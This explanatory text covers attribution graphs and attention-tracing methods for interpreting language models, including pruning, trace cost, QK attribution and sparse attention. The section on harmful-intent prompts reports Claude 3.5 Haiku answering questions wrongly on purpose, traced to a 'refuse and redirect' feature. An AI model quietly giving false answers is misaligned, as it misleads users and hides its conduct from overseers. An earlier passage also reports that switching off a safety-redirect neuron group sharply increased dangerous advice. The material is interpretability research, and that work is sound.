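The combined figure can be useful, but a researcher can recover it from the direct edges by following the paths. B passes on twice what it receives, so the error node accounts for 0.6 of the logit. The embedding accounts for the other 3.4: 1.0 through A alone, 2.0 through A and then B, and 0.4 through B alone. Ge and colleagues prove that, in general, the contributions of all the nodes without inputs, traced through the active features, add up to the value of the output. For pruning, researchers use a measure called influence, which they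 compute along the same paths but with normalized edges.

### How a model completes "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their attribution graphs with the acronym of an invented organisation. They gave their 18-layer research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The tokenizer represents capitals with a special "Caps Lock" token followed by lower-case letters, so the actual output was the single token "dag". The researchers traced the graph back from that token alone.

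The graph has three main paths, which begin with features active on the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. All three have positive edges to the same later nodes, and only the word's first letter, D, matters here. The researchers therefore grouped them by hand into one "supernode".

The word features have positive edges to features that promote a letter in a particular position, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These edges run from the words to the end of the prompt, so they pass through attention heads. The letter features then have positive edges to a "say DAG" feature and to the logit. Some paths have another step. For example, the "Analytics" features contribute mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", all at layer 13 or later. Each group of word features also has a direct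 edge to the logit, which represents what attention heads carried to the output without passing through any later feature.

To output "DAG", the model must also detect that it is writing an acronym that already has its N. Ameisen and colleagues point to two other groups with positive edges to the logit, which they labelled "in an acronym" and "in an N at the start of an acronym".

The edges in this account are calculated, but the researchers chose the labels by looking at the texts on which each feature was active, the tokens it promoted and the features it was connected to. They also decided which nodes to group and which to leave out of the simplified diagram. To infer that the original model uses these paths, they also had to suppress groups of features in the model and compare the effects with the graph.

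"National" has hardly any influence on the logit, which is surprising because a person would need the word to work out which letter comes after the N. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by affecting which tokens the attention heads attend to. They can't confirm this from their graph because it holds the attention patterns fixed. The documentation by Hanna and colleagues traces a similar example, "The International Advanced Security Group (IAS", in Gemma 2 2B.

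### What is linear and what is not

On a given prompt, each preactivation and each logit is a linear function of the embeddings, the errors and the activations of earlier features, plus a constant bias. This holds only while the attention patterns and normalization denominators keep their saved values.

Because of the threshold, a feature's activation is not a linear function of its inputs, so effects that pass through another feature may not be linear either. In the small graph above, suppose a researcher sets A to zero and keeps the other inputs the same. B's preactivation falls from 1.5 to 0.5. If B's threshold is 0.4, B remains active and contributes 1.0 to the logit, which falls by 3.0, as the paths through A suggest. If the threshold is 0.6, B switches off and the logit falls by the full 4.0. The graph for the original prompt is the same in both cases. In the original model, removing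 A could also change the attention patterns and the denominators, and the real MLPs might not respond as the transcoders do.

Linear preactivations also limit what a feature can compute in one step. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature that should activate when two digits add up to 5. Suppose each digit contributes separately to the feature's preactivation, and attention and normalization are the same for every sum. The preactivations for 1+4 and 2+3 then have the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs of sums contain the same digits in the same places. If the preactivation is above the feature's threshold for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be above the threshold for at least one of the wrong sums. The replacement model needs an intermediate step to avoid this, which is why graphs for addition contain lookup features.

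The graph leaves out inactive features by default, so it can miss an important part of the explanation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that are normally suppressed when a question concerns a known entity. To explain why the model answers a question, a researcher may need to know what kept those features off. The calculation also works for inactive features, because a preactivation below the threshold splits into contributions like any other, but it is hard to know which of tens of millions of them to include. To narrow the choice, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the unknown "Michael Batkin" and focused on features active on at least one prompt of a pair.

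### Connections that hold across prompts

The dot product of decoder and encoder vectors is the same on every prompt, but the routes through attention heads change with the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues call the fixed part of the connection the *virtual weight*. A table of virtual weights could not replace a graph for each prompt, because it would omit how features interact through attention heads.

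Many of these weights are meaningless. All features share the same stream, so two features can have a large virtual weight even if they are never active together. The researchers call this interference. They sampled 1,000 features that appeared in their graphs for addition and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share joined features that were never active at the same time. An attribution graph avoids this problem because it contains an edge between two features only if both are active.

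To filter out interference, the researchers multiplied each virtual weight $V_{ij}$, from source $i$ to target $j$, by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens, and TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many more of the top connections made sense when ranked by TWERA. But TWERA can also rank connections with tiny virtual weights highly if the features are often active together. It also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so TWERA gives their connection a value of zero.

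## The size and cost of a full trace, and how it is cut down

The circuit-tracer library computes an attribution graph for a prompt with a single command. A researcher can save the raw graph, including the matrix of direct effects that Hanna and colleagues describe, to a file and reload it later. The library can also write files for an interactive display, but it prunes the graph before writing them, so only the raw file can serve as a full trace. The page's web address stores any labels and groupings that a researcher adds in the display.

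The documentation gives these default settings:

| Setting | Default | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Output logits | the top 10, or fewer if they cover 95% of the probability | raw graph |
| Feature nodes | at most 7,500 | raw graph |
| Targets per batch of backward passes | 256 | speed and memory only |
| Share of node influence kept | 80% | display files |
| Share of edge influence kept | 98% | display files |

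The matrix of edges alone isn't a full trace, because a researcher can't use it to separate each activation from its weight or to recover an error vector from the size of its contributions.

### How the matrix grows

Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of 100 active features per token position. If the matrix has an entry for every pair of features and each entry takes 4 bytes, its size is easy to estimate:

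| Prompt length | Feature nodes | Matrix entries | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 2,000 | 4 million | 16 MB |
| 75 tokens | 7,500 | 56 million | 225 MB |
| 1,000 tokens | 100,000 | 10 billion | 40 GB |

The number of features grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, so the size of the matrix grows with the square of that length. If a model reasoned for 10,000 tokens before answering, the matrix would take up 4 terabytes. The matrix also grows with the square of the number of active features per token. At 235 per token, the average for the largest transcoder trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, each matrix would be about 5.5 times as large.

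These estimates leave out the error nodes, and a 26-layer model has 520 of these on a 20-token prompt. But at least half of the matrix's entries must be zero, because no two nodes can each have an edge to the other. A more compact file format could exploit this, but it wouldn't change how quickly the matrix grows.

At 100 features per token, a prompt of more than 75 tokens exceeds the library's default limit, so the saved file is not a full trace even before pruning.

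### The cost of training and the cost per prompt

Most of the computing cost comes before the first graph, when a group trains the transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimated what a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would cost for two of Google's open models:

| Model | CLT features | Training tokens | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | about 3,844 |

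The second model is 4.5 times the size of the first, but its CLT takes 18 times as much compute to train. Both estimates assume that the GPUs run at half their peak speed, which smaller groups may not achieve. Draye and colleagues used 136 GPU-hours for their CLT on Llama 3.2 1B. The same run would have taken about 20 GPU-hours at half of peak speed with one pass over the training text.

Researchers need to train a CLT only once per model. If training takes 210 GPU-hours and they use the CLT to make 10,000 graphs, training adds about 76 seconds of GPU time per graph.

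The time needed to trace a prompt depends mainly on the number of backward passes. Using per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and the limit of 7,500 feature nodes, Hanna and Ameisen needed a few seconds per graph for the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model. Memory can be a tighter limit than time, because a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model. The library therefore keeps the decoders on disk and loads them as needed. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models.

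People without a GPU can make graphs on a public website. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* reported in June 2025 that users had made almost 5,000 there, each taking a few seconds. The computation still adds up in large evaluations, so Ameisen and colleagues limited theirs to 260 short texts.

Reading a graph takes much longer than computing it. An experienced researcher needs about two hours per prompt, according to a figure cited in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025). The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers need a way to decide which parts to read.

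### Influence

Researchers rank nodes by influence, which is how much a node contributes to the output along all paths. Ranking by direct edges to the logit would miss the many important features that act only through other features.

The calculation begins by turning each edge into a share. For a target $t$, it takes the absolute values of all incoming edges and divides them by their sum:

$$N_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \rightarrow t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \rightarrow t}|}$$

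The shares into each target now add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the influence of one node on another is the total strength of all paths between them. Multiplying the matrix $N$ by itself gives the two-step paths, multiplying again gives the three-step paths, and so on:

$$M = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends because the graph has no loops, and the expression on the right gives its sum without adding the terms one by one. If there are several output logits, researchers average a node's influence on them, weighting each logit by its token's probability.

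A node's influence is the probability that a random walk backwards from the logit visits it. At each step, the walk follows an incoming edge chosen at random in proportion to its share. The walk ends at an embedding or error node, since neither has any inputs.

In the small graph from the previous section, feature B contributed 3.0 to the logit and feature A contributed 1.0, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. B received 1.0 from A, 0.3 from the error node and 0.2 from the embedding, which gives shares of 0.667, 0.2 and 0.133. All of A's input came from the embedding.

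| Node | Calculation | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.667) | 0.75 |
| Error | 0.75 × 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | (0.75 × 1) + (0.75 × 0.133) | 0.85 |

A is as influential as B, although A's direct edge to the logit is a third as large as B's. The four values add up to more than 1 because one walk can visit several nodes.

Influence has no sign, so a node that works against the output can rank highly. If one source adds 3 to a feature and another subtracts 2, their shares are 0.6 and 0.4. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead, but this would remove the second source from the calculation. In later ablation tests, influence predicted a feature's effect on the output better than the feature's direct edge did.

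### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through readable nodes rather than errors. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. It equals the probability that the backward walk ends at an embedding rather than an error node, which is 0.85 in the example.

The *completeness score*, which gives partial credit, is the share of all incoming edges that don't come from error nodes, with each edge weighted by the influence of its target. It equals the proportion of steps in the backward walk that don't land on an error node. In the example, the walk takes 2.5 steps on average and lands on the error node an average of 0.15 times, so completeness is 1 − 0.15/2.5 = 0.94.

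Ameisen and colleagues give scores for an example prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone". They give path lengths for a different one, the Copenhagen analogy. Both dictionaries had 10 million features, and the scores are for graphs after pruning:

| | CLT | PLT | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | "telephone" |
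| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | "telephone" |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | Copenhagen |

The CLT scores much higher than the PLT on replacement but only slightly higher on completeness. Path length may partly explain why the gaps differ. A walk ends when it reaches an error node, so it contains at most one step into error, and that step is a smaller fraction of a longer walk. The longer paths in PLT graphs would therefore raise their completeness without making it easier to trace an output back to the prompt.

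The averages over the 260 texts agree with the single-prompt result, which alone could have been unrepresentative. Switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change, while adding features helped less and less. Ameisen and colleagues also found that, with equal training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others.

Draye and colleagues report higher replacement scores (about 0.8) and completeness scores (about 0.95) for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They used different models and prompts from Anthropic, so the scores don't show that their CLTs are better than Anthropic's.

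### Pruning nodes, then edges

The standard pruning method has two stages:

1. Rank the nodes by influence and keep the smallest set that accounts for 80 percent of the total. Delete the rest, along with their edges.
2. Recalculate influence in the smaller graph. Score each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target, and keep the highest-scoring edges that account for 98 percent of the total.

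In the second stage, an edge's score is the probability that the backward walk crosses it, so an edge that supplies a large share of the input to an unimportant feature still gets a low score.

In the small graph, total influence is 2.5, and the embedding, A and B account for 2.35 of it. No two of them reach 80 percent of the total, so the first stage keeps all three and deletes the error node. The second stage deletes nothing, because even the weakest remaining edge has about 5 percent of the total score. The pruned graph has no error nodes, although 15 percent of the output came from one. To avoid rewarding such deletions, Ameisen and colleagues count deleted nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph.

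They chose the two thresholds by hand to balance detail against readability. With these settings, the number of nodes typically falls by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500, while completeness falls by about 20 percent. They also pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four different node thresholds:

| Node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
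| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cuts reduce completeness the least. Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04, while pruning it from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12. This was a short prompt, and many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### Building only the important part

It is wasteful to compute a whole graph and then delete nine tenths of its nodes. Adaptive expansion avoids this by building the graph outwards from the output:

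1. Compute the edges into the logits.
2. Estimate the influence of every node found so far, treating nodes whose inputs are still unknown as if they were errors.
3. Compute the edges into the most influential of these unexplored nodes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the graph reaches a chosen size.

The circuit-tracer library applies its limit of 7,500 feature nodes this way, updating its influence estimates from time to time. Mazur and colleagues also expand and prune in rounds, because a backward pass for every feature would be infeasible in the image generators they study.

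Early estimates of a feature's influence can be too low. If a feature affects the output only through features that the method hasn't explored yet, its estimated influence is zero. This probably matters little with a large limit, but with a small one the method may stop before finding a long chain of individually weak steps. A researcher who later wants the missing part has to run the model again, but one with a full trace can prune it again with different settings.

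### Grouping features by hand

Even 55 nodes are hard to take in at once, and many have nearly the same function. Researchers therefore combine nodes into *supernodes*, such as the group of three "digital" features in the acronym example. The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of the edges between their members.

Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by whichever similarity mattered for the prompt, which could be the text they were active on, the tokens they promoted, or their connections. They wanted features in a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically, by decoder vector or by connections, but no single method produced all the groups they needed.

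Their graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" shows how much judgement goes into grouping features into supernodes. One path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another from Michael Jordan to features for basketball. The Michael Jordan supernode contains a feature for that pair of tokens, but also features that respond to "Michael", features for other celebrities, and one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. The grouping is defensible because all of these features help to identify Jordan on this prompt, but another researcher could have chosen a different set.

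The finished diagrams have no replacement or completeness scores, so readers can't tell from a diagram how much of the output it accounts for. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to calculate the scores because the diagrams deliberately leave out necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that activate on maths problems.

### Describing graphs automatically

Two projects have since automated the grouping and labelling. *ADAG*, which works on graphs of a model's own neurons, records how much each prompt token contributed to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token. It groups neurons only if both of these profiles are similar, so two neurons that respond to the same word but push the output in opposite directions should be separated. A language model then writes several descriptions of each group. A second model predicts the profile from each description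 alone, and the pipeline keeps the description that gives the best prediction.

The test case was a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Each score is the correlation between predicted and actual profiles, so 1 is perfect. On eight groups that humans had selected, the language model's descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 and an expert's scored 0.78. For outputs, the model's descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's scored 0.65. The model had an advantage because only the best of its 20 attempts counted.

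*ADAG* also tested whether its groups had the effects their labels suggested. Llama 3.1 8B normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. When the researchers set a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero, the model answered "Texas" instead, with a probability of 93.4 percent. Setting a "Dallas Texas" group to zero reduced "Austin" to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent.

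A second test looked at a behavior that nobody had already mapped by hand. On one prompt, the same model gave dangerous advice about pills in 28 percent of replies. The pipeline found a group of 13 neurons, labelled "pills safety redirect". When the researchers switched this group off, the share of dangerous replies rose to 88 percent, but the share of incoherent replies also rose, from 5 to 21 percent.

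In Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, a language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt. Fixed rules then sort the features by where they are most active in these prompts. One feature in Gemma 2 2B seemed at first to respond to the word "is". On the new prompts it was active on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before the word "capital", so the rules labelled it "Say (capital)".

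For the Dallas question, the researchers compared their groups with those in a public graph that a person had annotated:

| | Probe prompting | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Features grouped | 458 of 1,182 | 21 |
| Supernodes | 8 | 5 |
| Completeness score | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Replacement score | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Successful swaps to Austin | 40 of 49 | 38 of 49 |

The first method's higher scores are expected, because it kept more than 20 times as many features. The human annotator did well to reach a score of 0.70 with only 21 features.

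The swaps are a fairer comparison. For each of the other 49 states, the researchers took a question about a city there, suppressed the groups for that state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, to see whether the model would answer "Austin". The two sets of groups did about equally well, though the human annotations supplied only the Texas side. Randomly chosen features never succeeded, and the most influential features succeeded in at most 6 of 49 cases, even when their total influence exceeded that of the labelled groups. High influence alone evidently doesn't identify the features that carry a particular concept.

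The method was less reliable on other subjects. Swaps succeeded 73 percent of the time between all pairs of states and 78 percent between book characters, but only 42 percent for company founders and 19 percent for painters. A swap counted as successful if any of seven combinations of groups worked, after a search for the best strength. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post about the method, limits its claims to short factual prompts on Gemma 2 2B, not long chains of reasoning.

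### What the unpruned graph leaves out

Even a full trace leaves out part of the explanation, because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed and has no nodes for inactive features.

Leaving inactive features out of the graph can hide why a model answered, as with the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppose one of these features receives an input of 3 from a source that is active on most questions and −4 from a feature for Michael Jordan. Its preactivation is −1, so it stays off and the model answers. The −4 may be why the model didn't decline, but the graph omits it because the feature that received it has no node.

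Saving the inactive features as well isn't practical, because 30 million features over 20 tokens would produce 600 million nodes. Comparing a known name with an unknown one, as Ameisen and colleagues did with "Michael Batkin", narrows the search, but the researcher must already suspect that the model's knowledge of the person matters. As a more general approach, they suggest ablating active features and looking for inactive ones that then switch on. They have not tried this, and it would take about 2,000 runs for a 20-token prompt, one for each active feature.

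Error nodes hide a different part of the computation, because the trace stops at them. At a replacement score of 0.8, a fifth of the influence on the output begins at error nodes, and the graph can't link that influence to any word in the prompt. PLTs are especially vulnerable because of their long amplification chains. If the transcoders lack one feature in a chain, the researcher may lose the connection to everything before it.

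## Tracing why the model attends where it does

An attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it shows what attention heads moved between tokens (the OV circuits) but not why they attended to those tokens (the QK circuits). This matters little on some prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that on many others it makes their graphs "essentially useless", because the choice of where to attend is central to the computation.

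### Two prompts with the reason missing

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features on the earlier "Sally" token to "say Sally" features and to the output. These edges show that the earlier "Sally" led to the output, but not why the model attended to that token rather than to "visiting" or "sad". The graph misses the matching step. The current token is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed the earlier "Aunt", so certain heads attend to "Sally" and copy it. Researchers call this induction and had already explained it in small models with no MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as a step backwards here.

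A reader who knows about induction can fill that gap, but a similar gap is harder to fill when a multiple-choice question asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the "B" token and to a feature active on the tokens after it, but doesn't link it to the year 1945. The researchers searched manually and found three features that seemed to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. The researchers could only guess how the features led the model to "B". Heads might attend to whichever option has a "correct answer" feature, or the model might mark "B" and "1945" as belonging together and use that shared marker to attend directly to the letter.

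### Splitting a score into pairs of features

A head's attention pattern begins as scores, the dot products of its query and key vectors, which a function called softmax converts into weights. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, the score for query position $q$ and key position $k$, where the residual streams are $\mathbf{x}_q$ and $\mathbf{x}_k$, is

$$s_{qk} = (W_Q\,\mathbf{x}_q)^\top (W_K\,\mathbf{x}_k) = \mathbf{x}_q^\top\, W_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

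This is linear in each of the two streams taken separately. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use that fact to explain the score. They write each stream as a sum of active features, a constant bias and an error, and multiply out the product:

$$s_{qk} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j \left(\mathbf{v}_i^\top\, W_{QK}\, \mathbf{v}_j\right) + \text{terms that involve a bias or an error}$$

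Here $i$ runs over the features active at the query position and $j$ over those at the key position, $a$ is a feature's activation, and $\mathbf{v}$ is its direction in the stream. Each term pairs one query feature with one key feature, and the terms sum to the score. Kamath and colleagues call this *QK attribution*.

Suppose the text is "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", and a head at the second "Mary" attends to "Sue". Let two features be active at each position, with the activations in brackets. The numbers are invented:

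| Query feature at "Mary" | Key feature "token after 'Mary'" (3) | Key feature "name of an aunt or uncle" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 |

The score is 4.5, and most of it comes from the two pairs that match. Kamath and colleagues found the same pattern in Haiku, where both matching pairs contributed strongly and the mixed pairs did not. The head's attention to "Sue" therefore had at least two separate causes, along with others such as a general tendency to attend to names.

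Softmax converts the scores at all key positions into attention weights, so the weight on one token also depends on the scores of the others. If the only other candidate token scores 2.5, "Sue" gets a weight of 0.88. Without the "token after 'Mary'" feature, the score for "Sue" falls to 1.2 and its weight to 0.21. If the other token scores −3 instead, the weight on "Sue" stays above 0.98 even without the feature. To explain the pattern, a researcher must therefore look at the tokens that received little attention as well as the one the head attended to. QK attribution gives the numbers for every position, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter. Many current models also change the query and key calculation according to position, and the features do not represent this influence.

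*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits the query and the key each into an average part and a specific part, which gives four terms instead of thousands. The two terms with the average key are the same for every key position, so they have no effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between a query's scores. Of the remaining two, the one with the average query shows which tokens the head favours whatever the query, and the one with the specific query shows which particular pairings attract attention.

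### Why the pairs multiply

With 100 active features at each position, an attribution graph needs 100 edges from one position into a target feature. A QK attribution needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions, and doubling the number of active features quadruples that. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, counting each token with itself, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a complete record would contain about 300 million terms. The attribution graph's matrix has 4 million entries. Ameisen and colleagues anticipated this "quadratic explosion" when they suggested QK attribution.

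Most of those terms concern heads that did nothing important, so it helps to know which heads carried a given edge. The standard graph can't supply this, even as a full trace, because each edge is already a sum over every route through the heads. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by making the edges shorter. They train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream at each layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers, so that an edge can pass through one head but never a chain of them. The part of an edge that attention carries, from source $s$ to target $t$, is then

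$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t \left(\mathbf{v}_t^\top\, W_O^h W_V^h\, \mathbf{v}_s\right) A^h_{ts}$$

where $A^h_{ts}$ is the weight that head $h$ at the target's position gives to the source's position. Each term is one head's *loading* on the edge. A researcher can pick an edge, find the heads with high loadings, and compute QK attributions for those alone.

SAEs shorten the edges, but they make attributions through the MLPs nonlinear, a problem transcoders were meant to remove. The team also tried keeping transcoders and adding trained features for the attention layers, but reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

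### The missing steps filled in

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt" had high attention scores because they attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only in the key calculation of selected heads. Induction stopped, and Haiku predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, perhaps because later heads compensated. When they also froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many.

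An earlier step had put the aunt feature on "Sally". Heads at "Sally" attended to the "Aunt" just before it, mainly because a "first name" feature in the query matched a "title preceding name" feature in the key. This match can't be the whole explanation, because in a text with several titled names, each name has to attend to its own title. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for later work.

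For the multiple-choice question, QK attribution supported the first guess. On any text, some heads tend to attend to tokens where a "correct answer" feature is active, and they do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Turning down "correct answer" features on option B and turning them up on another option changed the model's choice. The researchers could only partly explain how the feature became active on "1945", because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

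Sometimes the main clue is which heads carried the information. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when the color is red. In both graphs, the decisive features receive strong input from much the same features on "banana", which doesn't explain why the answers differ, but that input comes through different heads. Pairing a banana feature with "yellow" raised the attention scores of one set, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, and lowered those of another, the discordance heads. Pairing it with "red" did the reverse. When the team replaced some of the "yellow" signal with "red" in these heads' queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first worked out its own answer and then compared it with the stated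 one.

### Wrong answers to users with harmful aims

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case in which attention scores determine whether a model gives a true answer. A team there wrote 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the team put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, slightly worse than guessing. An ordinary graph of a wrong answer would probably show little more than the model copying the wrong letter.

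In 93 percent of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option, so the harmful context usually didn't change which option the model represented as correct. But the heads no longer attended to that option reliably, so the errors didn't come from a later layer reversing the heads' correct selection.

The team traced the change to a query-side feature they call "refuse and redirect". In ordinary text, it is active where the model detects a harmful request and offers an alternative. Steering this one feature downwards restored accuracy to 93 percent, and so did steering it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. The feature interacted with "harm detection" features on the key side. At a typical head of this kind, that pair lowered the score by 3.4 standard deviations relative to the average for 1,000 random pairs. Its interaction with the "correct answer"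 feature was negligible, which suggests that it does not work by cancelling that feature.

If harm detection lowered the scores of both options equally, softmax would cancel the effect, so the signal presumably has to be stronger on the correct option. The evidence for this is mixed. Weakening the harm-detection feature on the correct option did not consistently restore the right answer. Strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 percent, but this required steering at more layers, and earlier ones, than with the refusal feature. Part of the interaction also came from errors that no feature accounted for.

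The base model, not yet trained to be an assistant, scored 100 percent even with the harmful statements. Assistant training may have created the mechanism or extended one that already existed. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

### Fewer pairs to read

Another way to limit the number of pairs is to learn which ones matter. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, a post on a research project from the winter of 2023–24, did this for three layers of GPT-2 small. It trained two sparse networks similar to transcoders, one for queries and one for keys, to reproduce the attention pattern rather than the query and key vectors themselves. Much of the variation in those vectors affects only scores so low that softmax makes them nearly zero, so reproducing it would waste capacity.

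Each network had 2,400 features, which gave about 69 million possible entries for feature pairs across the layer's 12 heads. The researchers trained a mask to remove entries that weren't needed to reconstruct the attention pattern. This left between 25,000 and 51,000 entries, under 0.1 percent of the total, and the reconstructed patterns remained accurate. In two heads known from the Mary-and-John circuit, the most active pair linked a query feature to a key feature for names, which agrees with earlier work. But many other features were hard to interpret, and 80 to 95 percent of the features in both networks never became active. The method also must start with the full table of pairs, which could make it impractical for large models.

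Other researchers have looked for larger units than single features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds interpretable low-dimensional subspaces in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, and attributes attention scores to them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits $W_Q$ and $W_K$ into learned components, so $W_{QK}$ becomes a sum over pairs of components. Because these pairs come from the weights, researchers can study some interactions without running a prompt.

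Researchers can also replace the attention layers, much as transcoders replace the MLPs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs built this way for Qwen3 1.7B, with attention nodes that list their top pairs of query and key features. The graphs use low-rank sparse attention, which gives each unit a single output direction and so makes it easier to see what the unit moves. Explaining why a unit attends where it does remains complicated. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) found that performance dropped significantly when the units had fewer query and key dimensions, and therefore kept as many as in the original heads.

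### Retraining the model to attend less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model instead of the method. They add a gate to every pair of positions in every head, which either lets information through or blocks it completely. Further training then minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a limit $\tau$:

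$$\min_\theta \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}\!\left[\,|G_\ell|\,\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $|G_\ell|$ is the number of open gates at layer $\ell$. For GPT-2, the researchers set the loss limit at 3.50, compared with the original model's loss of 3.48. The retrained model used 0.22 percent of its possible attention connections. OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, used 0.44 percent with a loss limit of 2.29, compared with 2.25 for the original.

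A closed gate contributes exactly zero to an edge, so its share can be skipped. On ten pruned attribution graphs for GPT-2, finding which attention components carried the edges took minutes per graph instead of hours. The retrained model needed on average 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 percent of an edge. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80 percent of the connection from "large" to "small" in the retrained model, compared with more than forty in the original. Draye and colleagues did not make attribution graphs for OLMo because training a cross-layer transcoder for it would have cost too much.

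These reductions come from studying a retrained model instead of the original. The limit on the loss keeps average predictions about as good as before, but the retrained model can compute them differently. On a copying task, explaining the behavior took 61 heads before retraining and 9 after, so the computation had clearly been reorganized. A simple circuit in the retrained GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence about the original. The method makes more sense for a developer who is willing to deploy the sparse model.

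### Heads outside the task

When researchers label a head "answer selection" or "concordance", they describe what it did on the prompts they studied. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for checking such labels on a broad sample of text. It shows where a head attends across many examples and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens. They conclude that a head's behavior on the full range of text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". By June 2026, Neuronpedia offered the tool for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

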